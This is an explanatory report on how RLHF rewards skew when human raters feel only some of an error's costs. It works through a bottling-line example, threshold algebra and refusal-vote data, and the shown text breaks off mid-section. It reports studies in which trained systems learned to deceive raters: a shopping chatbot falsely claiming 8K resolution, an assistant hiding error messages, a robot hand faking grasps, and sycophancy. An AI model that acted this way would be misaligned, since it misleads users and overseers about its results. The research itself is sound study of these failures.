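# Human feedback from people who bear only some of an error's costs

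## How human feedback becomes a reward, and who pays for errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it in the final stage of training chatbots, and it also suits any machine whose decisions a person can approve or reject. For example, a bottling plant might have a camera system that stops the line when it detects a cracked bottle. The operator marks each decision to stop or keep running as right or wrong, and the company trains the next version of the system on those marks. The picture is often unclear, and a faint line on the glass may be a crack or a streak of water. After a needless stop, the operator spends a quarter of an hour clearing and restarting the line. A missed crack causes the operator no trouble that day, because the bottle turns up weeks later in a customer's kitchen.

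The operator here is a rater, meaning anyone whose judgment is used in training, such as a paid annotator, a chatbot user, a content moderator or a nurse. Raters seldom bear every consequence of the errors they judge. Following a single judgment through training shows why this matters.

### From a judgment to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the AI system against that model.

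Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes several forms of feedback: choices between two answers, scores from 1 to 5, graded scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", thumbs up or down, and picks from a set of generated images. Most developers convert these into pairs of one chosen and one rejected output. Anthropic's early RLHF work collected preferences on an eight-point scale but still reduced them to a binary signal before training. When several people judge the same output, developers also combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.

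Turning feedback into a label discards much of the information behind it. "Chosen" means only that an output beat the alternative on the screen, so both may be bad. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice, so an operator's mark against a stop looks the same whether they saw a streak of water or dreaded the restart.

The reward model is a second AI model, which takes an output and returns a single number, its score. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

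P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In words: the further A's score lies above B's, the more reliably raters pick A. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the differences count, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that goes with the book, points out. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction.

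To fit the reward model, developers compute a penalty for each pair of outputs, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is small when the model scores the chosen output well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one well above the chosen one. Developers then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the dataset. Suppose operators shown one kind of blurry picture prefer "keep running" to "stop" nine times out of ten. The average penalty for these pairs is lowest when "keep running" scores about 2.2 points higher than "stop", because 2.2 is approximately the natural logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds.

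Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and accept-or-reject marks apply to one output at a time, with no need for a comparison. A developer can train a model to predict the probability that an output will be marked "right", much as Lambert describes for models that learn from correct-or-incorrect labels on reasoning problems. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization is another algorithm for such one-directional signals.

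After that the reward model takes the rater's place. The system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

J = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new system, starting system)

where x is the prompt (or the picture of the bottle) and y is the output. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new system's output probabilities have moved from those of the system it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against it. The marks already in the dataset now stand in for the operator's opinion of every bottle the system will meet.

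Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the system directly from the preference pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward learning as a possible hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for combining different people's interests that nobody chose openly. According to the survey, DPO has the same problem because it does not address whose preferences count.

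More data does not fix this either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem about the ideal case, in which a rater sees everything, chooses according to the formula above, and makes unlimited comparisons. The choices then reveal how the rater values whole courses of events, up to an added constant. So when training works as intended, it copies the rater's weighing of outcomes, including its omissions.

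### Two errors and the costs they carry

In each of these settings, the system can take some cautious action, such as stopping a line, refusing a request, removing a post, raising an alarm or giving a patient priority. This report calls that action the intervention. A false alarm is an intervention when there was no harm to prevent, such as stopping the line for a streak of water. A missed harm is a failure to intervene when harm follows, such as letting the cracked bottle ship. Factories and software teams call a missed harm an escaped defect.

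An error's cost has two parts. The felt cost is the part that the rater bears or takes into account when judging. The unfelt cost is the rest, which falls on other people, or on the rater too late or too invisibly to affect the judgment. The operator feels nearly all of the cost of a false alarm but almost none of the cost of a missed harm, so the operator will want stronger evidence of a crack before a stop than the customer would.

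People can feel a cost without bearing it. An operator who thinks about the customer before pressing the button feels the customer's injury as a cost, but bears none of it. People also regularly ignore costs that they will bear themselves.

### Why a cost goes unfelt

Raters can leave an error's harm out of their judgments because it affects someone else, comes later, or is something they cannot see.

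In economics, an externality is a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders. Korinek and Balwit (2022) use this idea in *Aligned with Whom?* to distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever runs it, regardless of the effects on others. It is socially aligned if it takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, discovers that it sharply increases political polarization, and does not change course. The model does exactly what Mark wants, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. An operator who recognizes a crack and still marks the stop as wrong is in a similar position, so improving the operator's ability to see cracks would not change the label.

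When the harm from an error is delayed, however, the person harmed may be the rater. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping chatbot whose customers, simulated by a language model, rated the service at the end of the conversation, before they learned anything about how the purchase turned out. As the chatbot trained on those ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true utility fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing scored 0 and a purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. The ratings measured customers' predictions of how their purchases would turn out, and the chatbot could influence those predictions.

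An error can be hidden from the rater even when its effects are immediate. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software for a user and can hide error messages. When no error appears, the user cannot tell whether the installation succeeded or failed with the message suppressed. A user who takes silence as a good sign will rate a hidden failure more highly than one honestly reported, and the assistant learns to hide errors. More generally, when raters see only part of what happens, standard RLHF maximizes how good events look to them, given what they see and believe. Where that differs from what is really best, and each state of the world produces a fixed observation, Lang and colleagues prove that the trained system makes its results look better than they are, wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with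 a robot hand that people judged from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and an object, where it appeared to be grasping it.

The cracked bottle combines all three problems, since the customer drinks from it weeks later, out of the operator's sight. But each problem can easily occur without the others, and each needs a different fix. A sharper camera would show the operator a hairline crack, but someone else would still drink from the bottle.

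### Careless raters and vague instructions

An operator who taps "wrong" after every stop to get back to work gives the same feedback as one who studies each picture but considers only the downtime. Casper and colleagues list limited time, attention and care as one source of mistakes, and note that employers often pay raters by the example, which rewards cutting corners. They treat lack of information as a separate problem and the difficulty of some tasks as a third, because people can miss serious errors even with all the facts and as much time as they want.

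One way to tell carelessness from the effect of a cost the raters don't feel is to check whether the errors average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that errors act as noise when they are independent and scatter evenly around a stable preference, so they fade as labels accumulate. A shift that persists in one direction survives averaging and can enter the reward, even if the raters never influence one another. The paper is about the effect of stressful working conditions on raters, and it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet. The statistical point still applies to the operators on the floor, who all dislike restarts, so hiring more of them will not cancel the resulting bias.

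Careless answers can lean in one direction instead of scattering evenly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers did so in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. One-sided labels are therefore weak evidence that raters overlooked a cost they don't bear. Repeating the question is a better check, because a rater with no real opinion tends to answer differently the second time, while an operator who counts only downtime should give the same answer about the same picture a week later.

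That check fails when instructions are vague, because a rater can misread a question in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may consistently read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) finds the same problem in OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF language model, which told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of those words. The question "Was this stop right?" is also vague. It could mean "Was there a crack?", "Did the system follow the manual?" or "Was the stop worth the time?"

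An experiment could separate the two explanations. Clarifying the question while keeping the costs fixed should change labels that came from confusion, and changing who pays for the downtime while keeping the question fixed should change labels that came from exposure to the costs. Instructions such as "answer as the customer would" do some of both, so they are useful in practice but would not separate the explanations well.

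Honest, attentive raters can still produce a skewed reward. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) trained models on real ratings of how hazardous short road videos looked. They varied only which people rated which videos, keeping each person's workload and the number of ratings per video the same. By using past ratings to predict who would find a given video dangerous, they could raise a model's average hazard score by 3.58 points out of 100 or lower it by 3.46, compared with assignments that ignored past ratings. The share of videos that the model flagged as highly hazardous rose by about 12 percentage points or fell by about 9. Models with raised scores caught more of the real hazards but gave more false alarms, and models with lowered scores did the opposite. The experiment varied raters' outlooks but not their stakes, so it isn't direct evidence about how people rate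 when others bear the costs of an error. It shows how much a reward can depend on who gives the ratings.

### What the rater's judgment is for

Whether a rater's stake undermines a label depends on what the developer wants the label for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and most published work on RLHF never specifies which one applies. Practitioners are also unsure whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, which Lambert lists as an open question in *Lecture 8*.

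In the role of extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers and answer as the designers would if they had the time. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, a rater's private stake can only make the ratings less accurate. If the company wants a missed crack to count for a hundred needless stops, an operator who counts it for five is making a mistake, and the company has good reason to overrule them. This protects the customer only as far as the company cares about the customer, so if the company is mostly affected by downtime, its system will mostly avoid downtime.

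When annotators serve as evidence, they help establish something that doesn't depend on what they say, such as whether a dosage is correct or whether a community finds a phrase offensive. Dreading a restart doesn't make an operator better at telling a crack from a streak of water, so here too the stake distorts the judgment. However, Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they can know, to argue that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. Operators know things about restarts that an engineer in an office does not. Their experience makes them good witnesses to the consequences of a false alarm but gives them no special insight into the consequences of a missed harm.

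Annotators can properly bring a personal stake to their judgments when they serve as an authority, helping to decide how the system should behave. Their judgments then carry weight because of who they are, as a citizen's vote does, and not because they are experts. People affected by a decision have a claim to a say in it, so it is legitimate for operators to want fewer stoppages. But Coyne holds that a lone annotator has no such authority. It requires a random or representative group, something like a small legislature, and an organization that agrees to defer to it. A panel made up only of operators leaves out the customers, so its verdict isn't legitimate even though each operator's stake is.

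The choice of role also determines which quality checks make sense. Agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of accuracy when they are estimating a fact or imitating the designers, but Coyne argues that it is the wrong test for a body meant to represent different interests. Agreement can mislead even about facts, because operators who are all affected by the same downtime will agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that checks of this kind do not remove a bias that raters share. Mixing the roles also risks what Coyne calls responsibility laundering, in which a company selects raters who agree with it and then presents the result as the judgment of independent people.

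Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding on a role for each. On the bottling line there are at least two. The first is whether the bottle was cracked, a matter of fact about which anyone with good eyes and a clear picture can give evidence. The second is how many needless stops are worth one escaped crack. Reasonable people disagree about that trade-off, so either the company has to take responsibility for the answer or a group that includes customers has to give it. A single mark of "right" or "wrong" combines the answers to both questions, and nobody who looks at the training data afterwards can tell which question the operator had in mind.

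## How an unfelt cost changes the learned reward

The number of needless stops a company would accept to prevent one escaped crack also determines how likely a crack should be before anyone stops the line. A company that would accept 19 needless stops to keep one cracked bottle from a customer should stop the line whenever the chance of a crack exceeds 1 in 20. An operator who feels only part of the customer's harm will wait for a higher chance, and a little algebra shows how much higher.

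### The threshold for intervening

Let p be the probability of harm given the evidence, here the chance that the bottle in the picture is cracked. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed harm (a false negative). An intervention turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing carries an expected cost of p × C_FN. Intervening is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

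p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which intervening has the lower expected cost. The threshold is 0.5 when a missed harm and an unnecessary intervention have equal costs, and it falls as the relative cost of a missed harm rises.

Each of the two costs is the cost of a wrong decision minus the cost of the right one. Catching a real crack also takes a restart, so C_FN is the cost of an escaped crack minus the cost of the restart that would have caught it. A full table would list four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, but Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that decision rules rank in the same order under any such table as under one with a single free number. As long as being right is better than being wrong, that number is the threshold.

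Now suppose the rater feels a share a of the false-alarm cost and a share b of the missed-harm cost. The threshold becomes

(a × C_FP) / (a × C_FP + b × C_FN)

The change is easier to see in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. When the person giving feedback bears the full costs, the threshold odds are C_FP / C_FN. Partial exposure multiplies these odds by a / b.

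### The operator's numbers

Suppose a needless stop costs 1 and an escaped crack costs 19. The operator feels all of the downtime (a = 1) and a tenth of the customer's harm (b = 0.1). The threshold is 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05 with full costs, but 1 / (1 + 1.9), or about 0.345, with felt costs. The operator therefore gives the wrong mark to every picture in which the chance of a crack is between 5% and 34.5%.

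If 100 bottles each have a 20% chance of being cracked, stopping for all of them means 80 needless stops, at a cost of 80. Letting them all through means 20 escaped cracks, at a cost of 380. The operator feels all of the first cost but only 38 of the second, and so would rather let the bottles through.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them, and those preferences become the training data. Suppose each unit of expected cost lowers an option's score by one point. For one of these bottles, "stop" then scores −0.8 and "keep running" scores −3.8 under full costs, so a rater who felt the full costs would prefer "stop" about 95% of the time. Under the costs the operator feels, "stop" still scores −0.8 but "keep running" scores −0.38. "Stop" now trails by 0.42 points, and the operator prefers it only about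 40% of the time.

| Chance of a crack | Prefers the stop, full costs | Prefers the stop, felt costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 28% |
| 5% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 95% | 40% |
| 34.5% | over 99% | 50% |
| 50% | over 99% | 61% |
| 90% | over 99% | 83% |

The choice of units affects how far these percentages are from 50%, but not which side of it they fall on. If a unit of cost were worth only half a point of score, the figures for the 20% bottle would be 82% and 45%, still on opposite sides of 50%. Even when the operator's marks favor the right action, they favor it too weakly. At even odds of a crack, a reward model trained on them would learn that stopping is only slightly better, when it is better by 9 points.

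### More raters, equal exposure and concern for others

Hiring more operators makes the wrong answer more likely. Suppose each operator judges the 20% bottle independently and the majority decides. The majority would choose the stop, the right answer for the customer, only through chance variation in the votes. A panel of 11 would choose it about 25% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than 2% of the time.

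The threshold moves only when a rater feels unequal shares of the downtime and the customer's harm. If a = b, the shares cancel and the threshold stays at 0.05, however small the shares are. An operator on a one-week contract who feels a tenth of each stops the line for the same pictures as someone who feels all of both. So knowing that a rater has little at stake isn't enough to predict which way the labels will be biased.

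Equal shrinkage still does damage because it narrows the reward gap between stopping the line and shipping the bottle. With a = b = 0.1, the stop leads by 0.3 points on the 20% bottle instead of 3. The stop still wins if nothing else counts, but if the plant adds a second reward of half a point for sparing the line's brakes, the bottle ships. A 3-point lead would have prevented this. The penalty for drifting away from the starting system has a similar effect. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the system's starting odds of stopping by exp(lead / β), where β is the weight on the drift penalty. With β = 1 and a system that starts at even odds, a 3-point lead produces a stop 95% of the time and a 0.3-point lead only 57% of the time.

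Concern for others raises b, which lowers the operator's threshold most when b is small. Going from b = 0.1 to b = 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.345 to about 0.21, and an operator who counts slightly more than a fifth of the customer's harm prefers to stop for the 20% bottle. Going from b = 0.5 to b = 1 lowers it only from 0.095 to 0.05. Some people instead bear more of the harm than of the downtime. An inspector who would answer for every escaped crack but feels only a tenth of the downtime (a = 0.1, b = 1) wants a stop whenever the chance of a crack exceeds about 0.5%.

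An operator may care so little about an escaped crack that no evidence would persuade them to stop. The 19 in the example is the cost of an escaped crack minus the restart cost of 1, so the crack's full cost is 20. An operator who feels the full cost of a restart but less than a twentieth of that 20 will prefer to keep running even when the crack is plain to see.

### Whether people follow their payoffs

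So far we have assumed an operator who calculates costs and gives an adjustable weight to those that fall on other people. Psychologists have studied how real people respond to unequal payoffs since the 1960s, mostly with signal detection theory, which describes how people classify things from noisy evidence. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) explains that each thing a person sees or hears produces an internal impression of varying strength, which the person compares with a cutoff called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the impressions separate the two kinds of thing. The theory treats sensitivity and the criterion as independent, so an experimenter can change the payoffs and see whether the criterion moves.

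Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, give the criterion that earns the most. When wrong answers pay nothing, it is

criterion = ln(ratio of probabilities × ratio of payoffs) / d′

The criterion is the decision threshold in other units. Partial exposure moves it by ln(a / b) / d′, which is about 2.3 / d′ for the operator. A sharper camera raises d′, which makes the shift smaller.

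*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 319 people recruited online. They saw two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and said which had more. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points if it was on one side and one point if it was on the other. Points counted towards a cash bonus. To earn the most on these trials, a participant should have chosen the low-paying side only when at least 75% sure that it had more dots.

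People shifted towards the better-paid side, but by much less than they should have. Across the reward conditions, the median criterion lay 0.19 to 0.30 from neutral, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of the way to the best position, 0.67 to 0.74 away. Telling participants that one side was three times as likely to be correct calls for the same adjustment, and in that case they moved roughly 70% to 80% of the way. According to Locke and colleagues, most earlier comparisons also found that people respond less to payoffs than to probabilities.

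The shortfall also appears in other tasks. Locke and Robinson reanalyzed an experiment in which participants distinguished a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for identifying the high tone. The best criterion was −0.4, with 0 being neutral. Participants without symptoms of low mood or anxiety averaged −0.13, about a third of the way from neutral to the best criterion. Those with such symptoms averaged 0.05, a slight shift in the wrong direction.

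In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) varied the payoffs and the chances of a target appearing in each of two places. They could best predict people's decision criteria from the subjective value of the rewards and the subjective weight of the probabilities. On that account, three points don't feel three times as good as one. Locke and colleagues mention another explanation, that people like being right and will give up some earnings for it.

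Raising the stakes doesn't reliably make people avoid a serious error. In the memory experiments of *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had to say whether they had seen an item before, with little or no memory to rely on and serious consequences for one kind of error. The sensible policy was to avoid that error almost regardless of how familiar an item felt. In one experiment, participants still made the error at least 25% of the time on average, even though they received admonishing feedback after each one. A personal financial penalty in another experiment led to similar performance. Most people relied on useless evidence instead of following a simple rule, so plant operators who are told to stop when in doubt may not do so reliably either.

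Suppose the operator judges the chances correctly but, like the participants in these tasks, moves the threshold only a third of the way from even odds to the value the formula gives, measured in log odds. The felt costs would then give a threshold of about 0.45 rather than 0.345. Making the operator bear the full cost of every escaped crack would lower it to about 0.27, still far above the formula's 0.05. So the experiments support the formula's prediction of which way the threshold moves much better than its prediction of how far. The stakes were also small, and the participants bore all of them, so the results don't show how people weigh harm to a stranger.

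If the company asked operators only how likely a crack was and weighed the costs itself, downtime could still affect their estimates. Locke and colleagues tested something close to this. Their participants judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right and then rated their confidence, which should depend on the evidence and the prior chances but not on the payoffs. No participant's ratings fully met this standard. Some participants let the payoffs affect their ratings, and the others ignored both the payoffs and the prior chances.

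### When a cost is missing altogether

The operator in the example gives the customer's harm a tenth of its weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when something valuable gets no weight at all. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person would like more of each one. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy, a stand-in goal that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

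If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly to increase an attribute that the reward includes, so the process would not have converged.

That outcome may be tolerable if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. The person's utility, the resource constraint and the proxy must all be continuous and must rise with every attribute they depend on. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must also be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any level of utility, however low, there is some minimum for an omitted attribute low enough that optimizing the proxy ends at that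 level or below. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Given some technical assumptions, it is satisfied if returns diminish, so that the more of an attribute there is, the less a further unit of resources spent on it is worth.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, so a developer who evaluated the system early would see an improvement. Utility then levels off and falls. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of the four attributes.

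The theorem applies awkwardly to a machine that can only stop a line or keep it running, since the worst it can do is never stop. It fits better if the machine also controls the speed of the line and the thickness of the glass. If the machine were rewarded for output alone, it would thin the glass until something prevented it. Perhaps the thinnest bottles would start to shatter on the line, where the operator has to sweep them up. That would set a minimum thickness and incidentally limit the customer's loss.

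The theorem concerns attributes the proxy leaves out, not attributes it undervalues. With b = 0.1, the customer's safety still appears in the reward, at a tenth of its proper weight. Given diminishing returns, the machine can reach a point above the minimum level of safety where cutting safety further would lower the reward more than the extra output would raise it. The customer still gets too little safety. Under strong optimization, a rater with a slight concern for others may therefore be far better than a rater with none.

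Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the proxy can make steady gains, provided that the machine wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast. The person in their model, however, observes and cares about every attribute. An operator who revised the reward would still overlook the costs they don't bear.

### How optimization enlarges a small preference

An undervalued cost can still do a lot of harm, because training doesn't reproduce the raters' preferences in proportion. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a behavior more common in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, defined as endorsing a user's false belief, but their central theorem holds for any behavior that someone can score in an output.

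The theorem starts from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then gives the change in how often a behavior occurs:

change = covariance(behavior, exp(r / β)) / average of exp(r / β)

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting system's outputs. In words, training makes a behavior more common exactly when it is overrepresented among high-scoring outputs, with the highest scores counting most. A smaller β means stronger optimization and gives the top scores even more weight.

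For the 20% bottle, "keep running" leads by 0.42 points in the operator's felt costs. If the starting system chooses it half the time, the trained system with β = 1 keeps running 60% of the time, which matches the operator's preference. With β = 0.1, it keeps running more than 98% of the time, so it lets nearly all of these bottles through even though the operator is still ambivalent about them.

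Some developers leave the system as it is, have it produce several outputs, and use the reward model to select the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for this method, called best-of-N. In the bottling example, the size of the lead doesn't matter under this method. If an undecided system produces four outputs, at least one will be "keep running" about 94% of the time, and that output is selected whether it leads by 3 points or by a hundredth of a point.

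Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward's bias toward agreement to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the average gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log odds that raters prefer the agreeing ones. Because this is an average of log odds rather than wins, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose that on one prompt, nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth lose 99% of the time. The agreeing answers win most comparisons, yet their average reward is lower. By the same arithmetic, raters who usually care little about a risk but strongly reject its worst examples could still produce a reward that favors caution.

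The direction of the drift is less predictable outside the ideal case. When the formula fits the raters' choices badly, the tilt guarantees a gap in the reward only if it is large relative to the fitting error. Under strong optimization, a few rare outputs with very high scores can reverse the direction that the averages suggest. Training also has little variation to work on if the system almost always behaves one way at the start.

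In a test with three public reward models, Shapira and colleagues compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts containing a user's mistaken belief. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made a separate system more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. They produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect the reward models scoring an encouraging style higher. The theorem applies whatever the source of a reward's bias toward agreement, and an unfelt cost is only one possible source.

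### Reading the costs back from the choices

If costs determine choices, a developer might hope to infer the costs from the choices. Laidlaw and Russell analyze this problem, which is called inverse decision theory. Their running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. An observer who knows each patient's probability of a heart attack, given what the doctor saw, can look for the threshold probability at which the doctor starts treating. From that threshold, the observer can calculate the ratio between the cost of treating a patient unnecessarily and the cost of missing a heart attack.

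Only uncertain cases are informative. Nobody would quarantine a traveler who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so the decision to let that traveler go says nothing about how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. A traveler with some symptoms and no test result divides people according to their values. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when every case is clear, no method can recover the cost ratio from any number of decisions. Otherwise, the number of decisions needed to locate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

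ln(2 / δ) / (density × ε)

where the density measures how many cases fall near the threshold. Suppose the chances of a crack were spread evenly from 0 to 1, giving a density of 1. Then 185 marks would locate an operator's threshold to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If pictures near the threshold were ten times rarer, it would take about 1,850.

The method still works with some kinds of bad judgment. If a rushed doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, an observer who knows this can still recover the cost ratio. An observer who doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignored can often recover it too, but has to see more decisions and make further assumptions.

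Laidlaw and Russell are less satisfied with models in which people choose at random around their preferences, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. They point out that we wouldn't expect a doctor to leave some obvious heart attacks untreated at random. The operator example has the same flaw. With felt costs of 1 and 1.9, the formula predicts that the operator will prefer to keep running 13% of the time when the bottle is certainly cracked, and few operators would make that mistake so often. The formula is convenient for fitting rewards, but whether a predicted percentage is above or below 50% is more reliable than its exact value.

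Inverse decision theory, applied to the operator's marks, would give a threshold of 0.345, which implies that an escaped crack matters 1.9 times as much as a needless stop. That describes the operator correctly, but an operator who feels a tenth of a cost of 19 makes the same choices as one who feels all of a cost of 1.9. The threshold depends on b and C_FN only through their product, so no number of marks can distinguish a harm the operator doesn't feel from a harm that is small.

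An observer may infer even the felt ratio incorrectly. Laidlaw and Russell assume that people minimize their expected losses, but the participants in the payoff experiments did not. Someone who is paid 3 to 1 and moves a third of the way to the best criterion behaves like a perfect decision maker who is paid 1.4 to 1, so an observer would infer a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3.

Comparisons can recover some information that a single threshold doesn't provide. Laidlaw and Russell suggest checking doctors' thresholds against guidelines on the trade-off between treatment errors, or estimating separate thresholds for patients with and without insurance. The gap in thresholds between operators who pay for downtime and operators who don't would measure the effect of exposure, but it would not show which group, if either, weighed the customer's interests roughly correctly. A developer who knew a and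 b could run the threshold formula in reverse to correct the labels, but would have to learn a and b from another source, such as the complaints department.

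## Chatbot users and refused requests

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Most people who ask this have lost their own messages, but a few want to read a partner's. The intervention here is a refusal. If the chatbot refuses an honest user, the user goes without the answer. This kind of false alarm is called an over-refusal. If the chatbot helps a spy, the harm falls on the partner, who isn't in the conversation and can't rate the response.

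Users therefore resemble the bottling operator, and the threshold formula predicts that they will object to some refusals that the people at risk would have wanted. But unlike the operator, who doesn't know whether the bottle is cracked, users usually know what they want an answer for. The same thumbs-down can come from an honest user, who is right that there was no harm to prevent, or from a spy, who objects because the refusal worked.

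Feedback would still be misleading even if users cared about strangers as much as themselves. Suppose 100 people send the phone question and five of them are spying on a partner. A refusal does 1 unit of harm to an honest user, and being spied on does 40 to a partner. Refusing everyone does 95 units of harm to the honest users, while answering everyone does 200 to the partners, so a chatbot that can't tell the users apart should refuse. Now suppose all five spies repent and praise the refusal. The ratings would still be 95 to 5 against it. Each honest user correctly judges their own conversation but isn't asked about the other 99, and every rating counts the same however much harm is at stake.

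### Votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, read two AI models' replies, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user sent only one prompt.

Pasch sorted the replies into five categories. An ethical refusal turns down a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. Replies with ethical or technical disclaimers express the same kinds of reservation but attempt the task anyway, and everything else is a normal answer. A reply that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a language model, RoBERTa, to label the rest. The model matched the hand labels on 88% of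 the replies held back from training.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Some of this could be due to which models refuse most, so Pasch adjusted for the two models and for the length and relevance of their replies. After this adjustment, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

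Excluding ties, ethical refusals lost 51 comparisons for every 8 they won. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this ratio corresponds to a reward score about 1.9 points below that of the competing responses. For technical refusals, the gap was about 1.1 points. The gap between an ethical refusal and a normal answer would be wider than 1.9 points, because some of the competing responses were also refusals.

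Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, so the missing answer can't explain why ethical refusals do worse. Pasch suggests that users take an ethical refusal as a judgment on them, which would make it insulting as well as unhelpful. The answers that refusals compete against may also differ. If one model has no access to today's gold price, the other probably doesn't either, and its answer may be poor. Wording matters too. Ethical refusals that were longer by one standard deviation won 9 percentage points more often, and ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time against normal answers. Users seem to mind a reservation much less when it comes with some help.

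### Users who leave

Arena users come to compare models, and the site prompts them to vote. Most chatbot users never rate anything, but a developer can see whether they keep talking. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimates how much a refusal changes the chance that a user sends another message.

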